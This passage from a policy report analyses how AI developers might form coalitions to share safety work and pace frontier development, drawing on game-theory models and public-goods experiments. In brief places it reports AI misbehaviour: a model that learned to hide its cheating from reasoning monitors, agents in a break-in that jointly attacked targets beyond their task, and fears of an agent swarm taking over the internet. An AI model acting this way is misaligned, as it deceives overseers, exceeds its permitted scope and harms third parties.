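where the sum covers its partners' efforts and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the size of its team, including itself. The attrition rate *a* measures how much a lack of trust costs. Researchers who suspect their partners of opportunism hold back information, and the problem gets worse as partners are added. At an attrition rate of 0.1, a nation with one partner gets 91% of the team's potential output, and a nation with two partners gets 83%.

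Three nations can arrange themselves in four ways. They can all work alone, two can form a pair, all three can link to one another, or one can link to two others that are not linked to each other. The last arrangement is called hub-and-spoke, and its two pairs overlap in the hub. Silva and Yamaguchi look for arrangements that no nation or group of nations would want to change, counting only changes that would last.

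Which arrangement is stable depends on trust. When attrition is low, all three nations partner with each other. As it rises, the stable arrangement becomes hub-and-spoke, then a single pair, and finally no cooperation. Under the payoff formulas, these changes occur at attrition rates of about 0.15, 0.19 and 0.46. Overlapping partnerships through a hub therefore suit a fairly narrow range, where partnerships work well enough for some pairs to form but not all three.

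If two nations form a pair, the third does worse than either of them if there is any attrition. At an attrition rate of 0.1, each member of the pair gets 0.464 and the outsider gets 0.460. All three get the same total reduction, so they differ only in what they spend. The members can use each other's research, while the outsider has to do all of its own and so spends more. With no attrition, members and outsider spend the same and do equally well.

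The hub does better than its partners for a similar reason. Having two partners makes its own effort less productive, so it does less research but enjoys the same public good. In the imitation model, a developer that linked two trios could fall behind because it had to contribute separately to each. In this model, a single research effort serves both partnerships. Whether linking coalitions helps or hurts a developer therefore depends on whether the same work can count in both.

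### Why sharing the gains can shrink the club

Silva and Yamaguchi also let the members of a club pay one another after the research is done, so that all end up equally well off. The table shows the results with no attrition and leaves out each nation's basic income. The highest possible payoff is 0.5.

| Arrangement | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0.438 | 0.438 |
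| Pair: each member | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| Pair: the outsider | 0.472 | 0.497 |
| Hub-and-spoke: each nation, on average | 0.484 | 0.490 |
| All three linked | 0.490 | 0.494 |

Payments give each member a share of the club's total result, so each member considers how its research benefits its partner. In a pair, each member raises its effort from 0.167 to 0.222, and the outsider responds by cutting its effort from 0.167 to 0.056. Total reductions still rise from 0.833 to 0.944, but the outsider gets most of the gain because it benefits from the extra reductions while doing much less work.

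This makes the agreement among all three unstable. A member gets 0.494 by staying and 0.497 by leaving, so one leaves and the remaining two get 0.474 each. Without payments, all three would have stayed and got 0.490. Silva and Yamaguchi calculate that the nations are better off in total if clubs prohibit payments when the attrition rate is below about 0.094, and that payments help when it is higher.

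In *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2024), clubs of two or three countries grow to at least half of all countries, and everyone gains, when members use their money to pay outsiders instead of equalising results among themselves. Rival AI developers seem unlikely to make either kind of payment, apart from shared funding for a body like the Standards Authority, so the version without payments fits them better.

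With six nations and no payments, all six stay linked if the attrition rate is below 0.029, which means that each nation, with five partners, loses no more than about 13% of its potential output. At slightly higher rates, stable arrangements include overlapping pairs in which each nation has four partners, and others in which each has three. If members equalise their payoffs and there is no attrition, only two of the six cooperate.

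Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to developers. It treats one agreement among all six as equivalent to fifteen overlapping pairs, so it can't be used to compare them, although that difference determines the outcome when players imitate others. It also assumes that research never leaks out of a club. Silva and Yamaguchi acknowledge that leaks would weaken the incentive to join, and AI researchers often change employers, which could cause such leaks.

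### Which safety work can a club keep to itself?

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish AI safety itself from the means of producing it. A low risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, but the computing power and specialist staff needed to achieve it are scarce, and organisations that have them can withhold them from others. Even published knowledge may be of little use to organisations without the experts to apply it. A developer can therefore contribute to a public good through work it shares with only a few others.

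The five kinds of safety work in the table differ a good deal in this respect.

| Safety work | Can a club exclude outsiders? | Does that harm the public? | Structure the models favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of attacks and jailbreaks | For a time | Yes, once a fix exists | One inclusive coalition |
| Evidence of model copying | Yes | Not much | A small club of likely targets |
| Test methods | Yes | Sometimes | Overlapping pairs, or a hub |
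| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | One inclusive coalition, with legal duties |
| Published alignment research | No | Withholding it would | None gives a reason to contribute |

Sending a warning to one more company takes almost no effort, and the recipients need little trust in one another to use it. Silva and Yamaguchi's players all link up under these conditions. Overlap adds little, because members can easily pass a warning from one coalition to another. Exclusion is useful until a weakness is fixed, because publishing it would also inform attackers. After that, exclusion only leaves other companies' users exposed. In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a spying campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign two months earlier, and it banned the accounts and notified affected organisations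 before telling the public.

Model copying, often called distillation, means training a model on the answers a rival's model gives. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it was sharing technical signs of the activity with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Publishing all of those signs would have shown copiers what to change to avoid detection.

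Evidence of model copying is close to a pure club good because it mainly benefits companies whose models are worth copying. The public gains if it helps stop copies that lack the original's safeguards, but may lose if cheaper competitors disappear. Such evidence could still help provide a public good if developers join a coalition to get it and the same coalition also exchanges warnings about attacks. The Frontier Model Forum could work this way if members that join for commercial protection also contribute safety work.

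Keeping a test's questions secret can make the test more valuable, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. But outsiders can't judge a result if they don't know how the developer obtained it. One solution is to publish the tool and keep some of the questions private. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents probe another model for bad behaviour. Anyone can use it, so it is a public good. The mutual testing by OpenAI and Anthropic earlier that year was closer to a club good, because each company gave the other unusual access to its models. Such access requires a lot of trust, which favours pairs or a hub, such as a testing body that works separately with each developer. With a hub, the developers would not need to trust one another as much.

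Incident reports help other developers avoid the same mistake, but the company that writes one may face bad publicity and lawsuits, and could well lose more than it gains. Confidential exchange reduces this risk and might produce franker reports, but it excludes the people the incident harmed. In the Hugging Face break-in, the harmed party was another company with its own systems to secure. Developers sometimes report without receiving a members-only benefit in return, as Anthropic and Meta did when they publicly disclosed their 2026 incidents, but companies with less to gain from a reputation for openness may not. A larger coalition spreads the lessons further, but none of these models gives a company a reason to report against its own interest, as the duty to notify the European Commission's AI Office of serious incidents does.

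Published alignment research is the hardest case for a theory of clubs. In March 2025, OpenAI published experiments in which it penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. Any developer could use this finding to avoid the same mistake. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor how models reason. A coalition cannot reserve public findings for its members, so companies must have other reasons to publish them, such as attracting researchers or influencing what their rivals do.

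### How much secrecy does a coalition need?

Keeping some of a coalition's work secret gives developers a reason to join, but it denies that work to everyone outside. In the example with units worth 0.7, the condition for staying also determines the smallest share of its work a coalition must withhold to keep its members.

| Members | Smallest share withheld | What a developer outside receives |
|---|---|---|
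| 2 | 43% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 21% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 14% | 2.40 |
| 5 | 11% | 3.13 |
| 6 | 9% | 3.84 |

Larger coalitions can withhold less from non-members because a member that leaves loses access to more developers' work. This is a reason not to divide developers into small groups. If six developers form three separate pairs, each pair has to withhold 43% of the benefits of its work from non-members, and each developer ends with a net benefit of 2.0. If all six form one coalition, it withholds only 9% and each member ends with 3.2. A developer outside the agreements also does better, receiving 3.84 instead of 2.40.

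But a coalition that withholds only 9% can't start small, because if it had two members, each would do better by leaving. It would have to withhold more at first and publish more as it grew. The models don't explain why members would agree to publish more if they were using the withheld work to stay ahead of their rivals.

Developers can also withhold work from non-members for a limited time. Suppose a warning is useful for 100 days and equally valuable on each of them. A coalition of six then needs a head start of about nine days, and a pair needs 43. If most of the value comes in the first few days, a shorter delay is enough. If the warning is about a jailbreak, members could use the delay to prepare a fix, and the public might lose nothing. But if an agent has broken into another company's systems, nine days is a long time for that company to wait for the warning.

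## What do models built for AI developers predict?

The treaty and club models put AI developers in the place of countries. Other models have AI researchers or companies as their players from the start. These models deal only a little with exchanging safety work and more with taking precautions and slowing down, so they are most useful for pacing.

### A commons of AI researchers

By 2019, one survey had found 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, most of them voluntary. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) examines when people would follow such principles without enforcement. The players in its model are individual researchers in groups such as laboratories, and each either follows a proposed norm or ignores it. The norm could be to share safety work or to hold back a risky project, so the model is relevant to both sharing and pacing.

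Each player starts with 1 and gives up *c* to follow the norm. If enough members of a group follow it, the group is safe. Otherwise, with probability *r*, every member loses a fraction *m* of what it started with. Only the product *rm* matters, so a likely small loss can have the same effect as an unlikely large one. Both *r* and *m* describe the risk as players perceive it, which may differ from the real risk.

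Within a group, a player that ignores the norm always ends up ahead by *c*. Cooperating pays only if it makes the difference between failure and success. If a group of *N* needs *n*\* cooperators, and a share *x* of the whole population cooperates, then cooperation spreads when

$$rm\binom{N-1}{n^*-1}x^{\,n^*-1}(1-x)^{N-n^*} > c$$

The part after *rm* is the chance that exactly *n*\* − 1 of the other members cooperate, so that one more cooperator decides whether the group succeeds. In the table, a player loses half of their starting amount on average if the group fails (*rm* = 0.5) and gives up a tenth of that amount to cooperate. Half of each group must cooperate to avoid failure.

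| Group size | Cooperators needed | Cooperation starts to spread at | It stops spreading at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11% of players | 89% |
| 6 | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | never | – |

In a group of twenty, one player's choice so rarely decides the outcome that cooperating is never worthwhile. The simulations, which use 100 players in groups of up to twenty, give similar results. LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation does best in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high.

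The table also shows why chance matters. A single cooperator does worse than everyone else, and imitation soon eliminates cooperation. But players sometimes change strategy at random, and enough of these changes can take the population past the tipping point. In a population of 100, that takes about a dozen cooperators if players are in groups of three and about twenty if they are in groups of six. Chance can also undo cooperation. In some simulations, the population spends most of its time with almost no cooperators, even though a mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable.

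### What this adds to the case for several coalitions

LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that small, decentralised groups may do better than one set of principles for everybody. Part of their explanation is that people copy groups they see succeed, which is close to the argument of the 2020 coalition model. The other part is that a contribution is more likely to be decisive in a small group. That gives developers that know the payoffs more reason to contribute, even without imitation, so small groups could help them too.

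However, the model does not include overlapping membership, since each player belongs to one randomly chosen group at a time. The groups also represent laboratories and university departments, so the result is weak evidence about coalitions of companies.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a failure harms only the group that failed. This may be reasonable when the harm is a laboratory's lost reputation, but not when it is an AI disaster. Suppose that six developers form two trios, ABC and DEF, and that a failure in either trio harms all six. A's cooperation now matters only if it is decisive in ABC and DEF also succeeds. When half of all developers cooperate, the chance that A's cooperation matters is 25%, compared with 31% in a single group of six. When one in ten cooperates, it is 0.5%, compared with 7%. The trios have clearly lost their advantage, though they do worse partly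 because they need four cooperators between them, while the group of six needs only three.

The paper also warns against combining many proposals in one document, because anyone who objects to one part may reject the whole. For example, if a company has an 80% chance of accepting each of five unrelated promises, it has only a 33% chance of accepting all five. This is an argument for separate agreements on separate subjects. If each company signed only those it could accept, memberships would overlap without anyone planning it.

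### Voluntary promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) uses similar imitating players to study a race between developers. A developer that skips precautions moves faster but risks losing what it has gained. Penalising every developer that takes risks can do harm, because some risks are worth taking for innovation. Results in the model are better when developers choose whether to commit to safety and only those that break their commitment are penalised.

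Precautions slow developers down in this model, so it applies to agreements on pacing rather than sharing. Developers are free to stay out, but if they join and then cheat, their peers or an institution penalize them. The result therefore supports voluntary agreements that include penalties for cheating. The White House accord of September 2026 has no such penalties.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

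The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many people at Meta also signed, but xAI was notably absent.

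In September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace developers' ability to understand and control it. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together to attack targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

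He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would each give outside evaluators employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The plan thus begins with companies acting alone and ends with one inclusive agreement.

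*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk supported the proposal on the day it appeared. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI, in a reply quoted in Manton Reece's blog post, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

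In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would include embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company racing to stay in the lead also makes its rivals race.

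### Two firms and a shared disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published twelve days after Amodei's first proposal, models whether companies would ever pace themselves without a law. In some earlier models of AI races, developers decide only once how much safety to sacrifice. In this model, they can observe each other and change course at any time.

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capabilities exceed the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

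Before a disaster, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$$

where *A<sub>i</sub>* is its own capability and *A<sub>j</sub>* its rival's. Since α is larger than β, a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from equal progress by its rival. Both firms therefore earn more when they advance together. Pacing means that both advance at exactly the speed of the safety threshold.

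The table applies this formula to two firms that both start at the threshold and never change strategy. Its parameters come from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), but it assumes that the danger is constant above the threshold. A period is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. A hazard of 0.3 means that disaster occurs after 3.3 periods on average. Payoffs are discounted profits per unit of initial profit.

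| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Racing while the rival paces | Pacing while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing each other to pacing together, so restraint cannot last. At 0.9, both prefer pacing together. A firm would gain by racing if its rival kept pacing, but would lose if its rival began to race too. At 1.2, racing alone earns less than pacing together, so neither firm has a reason to race, even if its rival would never respond.

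These three cases correspond to three regions:

| Hazard | In these settings | Which outcomes are stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing, and the upper cutoff is the extra growth for a firm that races alone. If the hazard increases with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

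Permanent racing is unstable at 1.2, even though a firm that paces against a racing rival gets only 0.24, because firms can change course. A firm that is slightly ahead can wait at the threshold, where there is no danger, and start racing again before its rival catches up.

### Why can fear of a common loss be enough?

In most of the earlier games, a free-rider benefits from other developers' work and suffers no harm. Here, a firm that races past the safety threshold risks its own profits as well as its rival's, so each firm's wish to survive partly protects the other.

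In the region where both outcomes are stable, a firm's restraint still depends on how its rival would respond. The rival would respond without any agreement or institution, because a firm that has fallen behind has its own reasons to catch up. In the region where only pacing is stable, restraint doesn't require a threat.

A voluntary agreement could make a difference in the middle region, because each firm's choice there depends on what it expects the other to do. A firm may also lose little by trying to start cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never slowed. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

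The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that a developer will slow down alone if it is worried enough. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI had just seen what its own agents could do, and a short pause to fix a known problem is a much smaller sacrifice than lasting restraint.

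The model is less reassuring about how much danger firms will accept. At a hazard of 0.3, the chance of disaster within five periods is 78%, and both firms still prefer to race. They do so because they count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Impatience doesn't explain the result, since with a constant hazard, the cutoffs are the same however much the firms discount the future.

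An agreement that would have worked earlier can fail later, even though the danger has grown. A pause does not make existing AI models safe, so if capabilities are already above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, the firms would rather keep racing than wait.

### Hidden progress

Companies use new AI models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During that time, a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead, which it keeps when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

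In the settings above, with a hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 periods. At a hazard of 0.6, where firms have less to fear from a disaster, the limit falls to 0.09 periods. Above a hazard of 1, pacing can last however long the lag is, because a firm doesn't benefit from racing even when nobody notices.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by revealing progress before release, and the paper names METR as an example. This gives Amodei's first step a more precise purpose than general openness. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only when serious government penalties back them up. That objection is too strong in the middle region, where a rival's likely response can deter a firm without any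 official penalty.

But the information has to reach the rival, and the audits under the White House accord don't ensure that it does. For pacing, evaluators would have to tell other developers at least how fast a company is advancing. Companies may be reluctant to let evaluators share this, since it is also what a competitor would most like to know.

### One fast outsider

The models by LaCroix and Mohseni and by Fudenberg and Koh don't compare one agreement with several overlapping ones, and neither does the work on commitments by Han and his colleagues. With only two firms, there are no coalition structures to compare. But the danger in the two-firm model depends on the most capable firm, not on the average, which clearly implies the same for a larger group.

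Suppose A, B and C agree to pace while D races. The danger soon becomes the same as if everyone had raced, and A, B and C also lose business to D. In the table above, at a hazard of 0.9, a firm that keeps pacing against a racing rival gets 0.26, but would get 0.34 by racing too. So the three members would do better to abandon their agreement.

A sharing agreement doesn't collapse in this way, because D can't make a warning useless to A, B and C, even though it can free-ride on any warning that becomes public. A small sharing agreement can therefore be worth having even if most developers stay out of it.

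Dividing developers into several pacing agreements does not solve the problem. Suppose that each of six developers has a 90% chance of keeping its promise to slow down, independently of the rest. Developer A's restraint can succeed only if the other five also slow down, which has a 59% chance of happening. That chance is the same whether the six form one agreement, two separate trios, or the overlapping trios ABC, CDE and EFA. Small groups make each member more important only when each group can succeed or fail on its own.

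A pacing agreement needs to include only the developers that could reach the frontier while it lasts. If its members are well ahead, they can slow down until an outsider catches up. At a pacing speed of 0.5, a lead of half a unit of capability would let them do so for one period. This is one way in which inequality among developers matters.

Some supporters of pacing apply similar reasoning to countries. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, as its open models are catching up. An agreement among American developers would therefore give them more time, but how much would depend on companies that have not signed it.

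Overlap might still help with verification. A developer that belonged to two groups could tell each group what it had seen in the other, and a trusted evaluator working inside several companies could do the same without giving any of them direct access to a rival. This would help members find out sooner that someone had started racing, but it would not protect them from a developer that had never given anyone access.

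### Can sharing make pacing easier?

Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as fixed, but developers that share safety work could increase it by avoiding duplicated effort and learning from each other's mistakes. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, where previously the firms could only race, and permanent racing is no longer stable at a hazard of 0.9.

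When safety advances faster, firms give up less by matching its speed, so pacing becomes easier. Several small sharing agreements could therefore help a larger pacing agreement hold, though several small pacing agreements could not replace it. But sharing may not be enough. If the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, permanent racing remains stable at some levels of risk even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

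## What have experiments and other industries shown?

The models produce different results for several agreements because they rest on different assumptions about how developers decide. In laboratory experiments, people make the decisions, usually students playing for small sums in games where the experimenter knows exactly what each contribution is worth. Evidence from the chemical industry, nuclear power and forestry is more relevant because it concerns companies, but it is harder to interpret.

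### Do people give more when they have two groups?

In *Two are better than one!*, Bernasconi, Corazzini and colleagues (2009) offered groups of four people two identical public goods instead of one. The incentives didn't change, because a token benefited the same people by the same amount whichever good it went to. Participants still gave more in total when there were two goods. According to McCarter, Samek and Sheremeta (2014), in *Divided Loyalists Or Conditional Cooperators?*, the increase did not last for the whole session. It may have come from how the choice was presented, since people who see two goods may feel inclined to give something to each. A company deciding on a research budget is probably less susceptible to this.

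Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter (2003), in *Living in Two Neighborhoods*, tested overlapping groups. They arranged nine people in a three-by-three grid. Each person belonged to one group with the two others in their row and another with the two others in their column. In each of 20 rounds, everyone received 20 tokens for each group. Each token contributed to a group returned 0.6 to each of the group's three members. The experiment had 126 people in these overlapping groups and 48 people who each belonged to a single group of three.

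Contributions per group were almost identical in the two versions. They began at about 12 tokens and fell to about 3 by the last round, so belonging to two groups did not make people more generous.

The experiment also casts doubt on an assumption that Vasconcelos and colleagues call essential, that a player behaves the same way in all its coalitions. Most participants treated their groups separately. When a person's partners in one group gave an extra token on average, that person gave about 0.7 tokens more to the same group in the next round and less than 0.1 more to the other. However, participants were anonymous, so a bad reputation in one group could not carry over to the other. An AI developer's bad reputation can carry over if its conduct becomes known.

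McCarter and colleagues got a more favourable result for overlap. Each of their 104 participants belonged to two groups of four and had 160 francs, an experimental currency, to divide between the two groups and a private account. Some participants had the same three partners in both groups, while others had three different partners in each. Contributions averaged 17.7 francs with different partners, 57% more than the 11.3 francs with the same partners.

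McCarter and colleagues explain this by conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. A person in two groups with different members can move money from the less cooperative group to the more cooperative one, which encourages its members to keep giving. If both groups have the same members, there is no better group to move money to.

Falk and colleagues gave people a separate budget for each group, which may be why they did not see this increase. The time of a developer's safety staff is more like a shared budget, because an engineer who spends a week on one agreement can't spend that week on another. But in the version with different partners, everyone in a session was linked through their groups. That left only four independent observations, so the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

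### A small group inside a large one

Real AI agreements are mostly nested, with a small core group inside wider groups. *Cooperation in Local and Global Groups* (Fellner and Lünser, 2008) studied a similar structure with 128 students. Each student belonged to a local group of four, and two local groups made up a global group of eight. In every round, students divided 20 points each between their local group, their global group and a private account.

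In both versions, a point given to the local group was worth 1.6 in total and returned 0.4 to the giver. In one version, a point given to the global group was also worth 1.6 in total, but it returned 0.2 to the giver because more people shared it. In the other version, a point given to the global group was worth 2.4 in total and returned 0.3.

| Average per round | Global point worth 1.6 | Global point worth 2.4 |
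|---|---|---|
| Given to the local group | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| Given to the global group | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Kept | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Share of the highest possible payoff | 86% | 64% |

When both goods were equally valuable, people gave almost everything to the local group. When the global good was worth more, most contributions went to it at first, but those contributions fell steadily. Local contributions held up and overtook global ones in the second half of the session. People also gave less in total in this version, even though their contributions could achieve more.

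The local group returned more to the giver. It was also the only group in which members could see what each person gave, and the screen highlighted its most generous member. Fellner and Lünser think this visibility made local cooperation easier to sustain, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the higher return.

Other experiments have also found that people favour the smaller group unless the larger one offers clearly more. In Blackwell and McKee (2010), *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?*, participants in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan all gave more to a good that benefited a small group than to one that benefited a larger group.

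The evidence is less clear on whether contributions to a larger group reduce contributions to the smaller one. Blackwell and McKee found that people gave more to a global good when its return per person was higher, and did not cut their local contributions (*Only for my own neighborhood?*, 2003). Fellner and Lünser object that this result rests on a single independent observation per version of the experiment. Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues raised the global return step by step in an online experiment (*Multilevel Public Goods Game*). Contributions moved from the local good to the global one, and the total did not increase.

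On balance, this evidence suggests that a new agreement among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would draw some effort away from the wider accord. The smaller agreement could still be worthwhile if the three companies can see one another's work and therefore keep contributing.

### When each project needs a minimum

Some safety work is useless below a certain scale. For example, a shared testing centre with half the computing power it needs may be unable to test a frontier model at all. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) studied such projects in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, with 240 people in groups of four.

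In each of 12 rounds, everyone had 55 tokens to keep or contribute. A project paid out only if it received at least 132 tokens, an average of 33 per member. If it fell short, contributors lost what they had given. Successful projects also paid each member a bonus, and the experimenters varied its size to make some projects better than others.

| Projects on offer | Average contribution | Rounds in which a project reached the minimum | Average earnings |
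|---|---|---|---|
| One | 37.4 | 81% | 189 |
| Four identical | 28.3 | 48% | 143 |
| Four identical, one highlighted at random | 30.2 | 63% | 166 |
| Four, one better than the rest | 36.2 | 81% | 188 |
| Four, one worse than the rest | 27.2 | 38% | 130 |

Three-quarters of the groups with a single project reached the minimum in the first round, but none of the groups with four identical projects did. If four people each pick one of four projects at random, they all pick the same one only once in 64 tries on average. Members of the four-project groups earned about half of the 110 points in the first round that they would have had if nobody had contributed. Some then gave up, and people who contributed nothing were about four times as common in these groups as in groups with one project.

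The problem disappeared when one project was clearly better than the others. Highlighting one randomly chosen project seemed to help somewhat, though the improvement over four identical projects was too small to be statistically reliable. In the last version, one project stood out but paid slightly less than the other three, which were indistinguishable from each other. Groups would have done better to agree on the project that stood out, but most members tried to agree on one of the other three.

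The groups in the table had enough tokens to fund only one project. Corazzini and colleagues gave other groups four times as many, enough to fund all four projects, which was like dividing one large project into four small ones. These groups usually funded at least one project but funded all four only 24% of the time. They contributed 44% of their tokens, compared with 68% in groups with a single project.

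This is a reason not to set up several similar testing bodies that each need their own computers and staff. It doesn't apply to exchanges of warnings, because a single warning is useful by itself. Developers can discuss their plans before committing money, which should make agreement easier. However, they would have to guess the minimum needed, whereas the participants knew it exactly.

### One member in two groups

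In the overlapping trios ABC, CDE and EFA, developers A, C and E each have to serve two coalitions with one safety staff. *The Market for Talent* (Ramalingam, Stoddard and Walker, 2018) tested a simpler case with two groups, ABC and CDE, that shared only C. Everyone, including C, had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed to a group returned 0.6 to every member of that group. The experiment compared twelve such pairs of groups with ten separate trios.

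C usually favored one group. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the group whose other two members gave more in the first round collected more over the whole session. The leading groups collected an average of 32.1 tokens per round, the trailing groups 17.0, and separate trios 34.2. Overlap therefore left one group worse off than a separate trio without making the other better off.

C gave 11.6 of its 20 tokens in total to the two groups, less than its partners in the leading group gave to that group alone. Members of each group could see what C gave them but not what it gave the other group. When the experimenters showed everyone both contributions, C's total rose to 17.1 tokens, and the trailing groups partly recovered.

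This finding is useful for AI developers because the remedy takes little effort. A developer that belongs to two confidential exchanges can contribute little to either, and the partners in each may assume that the developer is busy with the other. The Frontier Model Forum could reduce this problem by telling members how much each company had contributed, without revealing the contents to outsiders. Ramalingam and colleagues also let groups expel members by majority vote, which stopped the decline in both groups, but expulsion is a penalty that an agreement without enforcement would not include.

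In a later experiment, reported in *Competition for talent*, Ramalingam, Stoddard and Walker (2025) gave C twice as many tokens, enough to match its partners in both groups. According to the paper's supplement, contributions rose to 66% of the maximum, from 52% when C had the same budget as everyone else. Making C's tokens more productive did not help. Partners seem to have judged C by how many tokens it gave rather than by how much those tokens produced. A developer that links two coalitions may therefore need enough staff to make a full contribution to each, even if its engineers are unusually good.

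### Has anyone tested the information mechanism?

None of these experiments tests the explanation in the 2020 model, and no direct test appears to exist elsewhere. The experimenters told participants how contributions paid off, whereas the players in the model don't know this and imitate others. In the games without a minimum, the private marginal return was also always below 1, so contributing had no hidden private gain that overlap could help players discover.

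Experimenters could test the model directly by setting the private return at, say, 1.5 and hiding it from the participants. Six people would play either as one group or in all fifteen possible pairs, and would see one another's average payoffs after each round. If the model is right, contributions should fall in the single group and rise in the pairs. Another version with parallel pairs would show whether the overlap itself matters.

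Experiments with a single public good have tested parts of the argument. In *Social Learning and the Demise of Costly Cooperation in Humans*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) found that people cooperated least when they could see what successful players did. Participants copied those players, who tended to contribute less. This closely resembles the imitation that destroys the inclusive coalition in the 2020 model.

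People also learn by trial and error, not only by imitation. In *Learning in a Black Box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016), participants were told nothing about the structure of the game or about other players' actions and payoffs. They still adjusted their contributions, and they searched differently depending on whether their own payoffs had risen or fallen. A developer that learned this way could discover that its safety work benefited it even in a single inclusive coalition. The results would have to come soon after the work and not depend too much on luck, which is more likely for fixing jailbreaks than for long-term research.

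### Responsible Care, a promise without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes for areas such as pollution and accident prevention. Companies had to adopt it to remain in the association, but during the 1990s the association did not expel any company for neglecting it.

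King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using official data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities. Members were typically dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

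Companies with a pollution problem had more reason to join, so slow improvement doesn't prove that the programme failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

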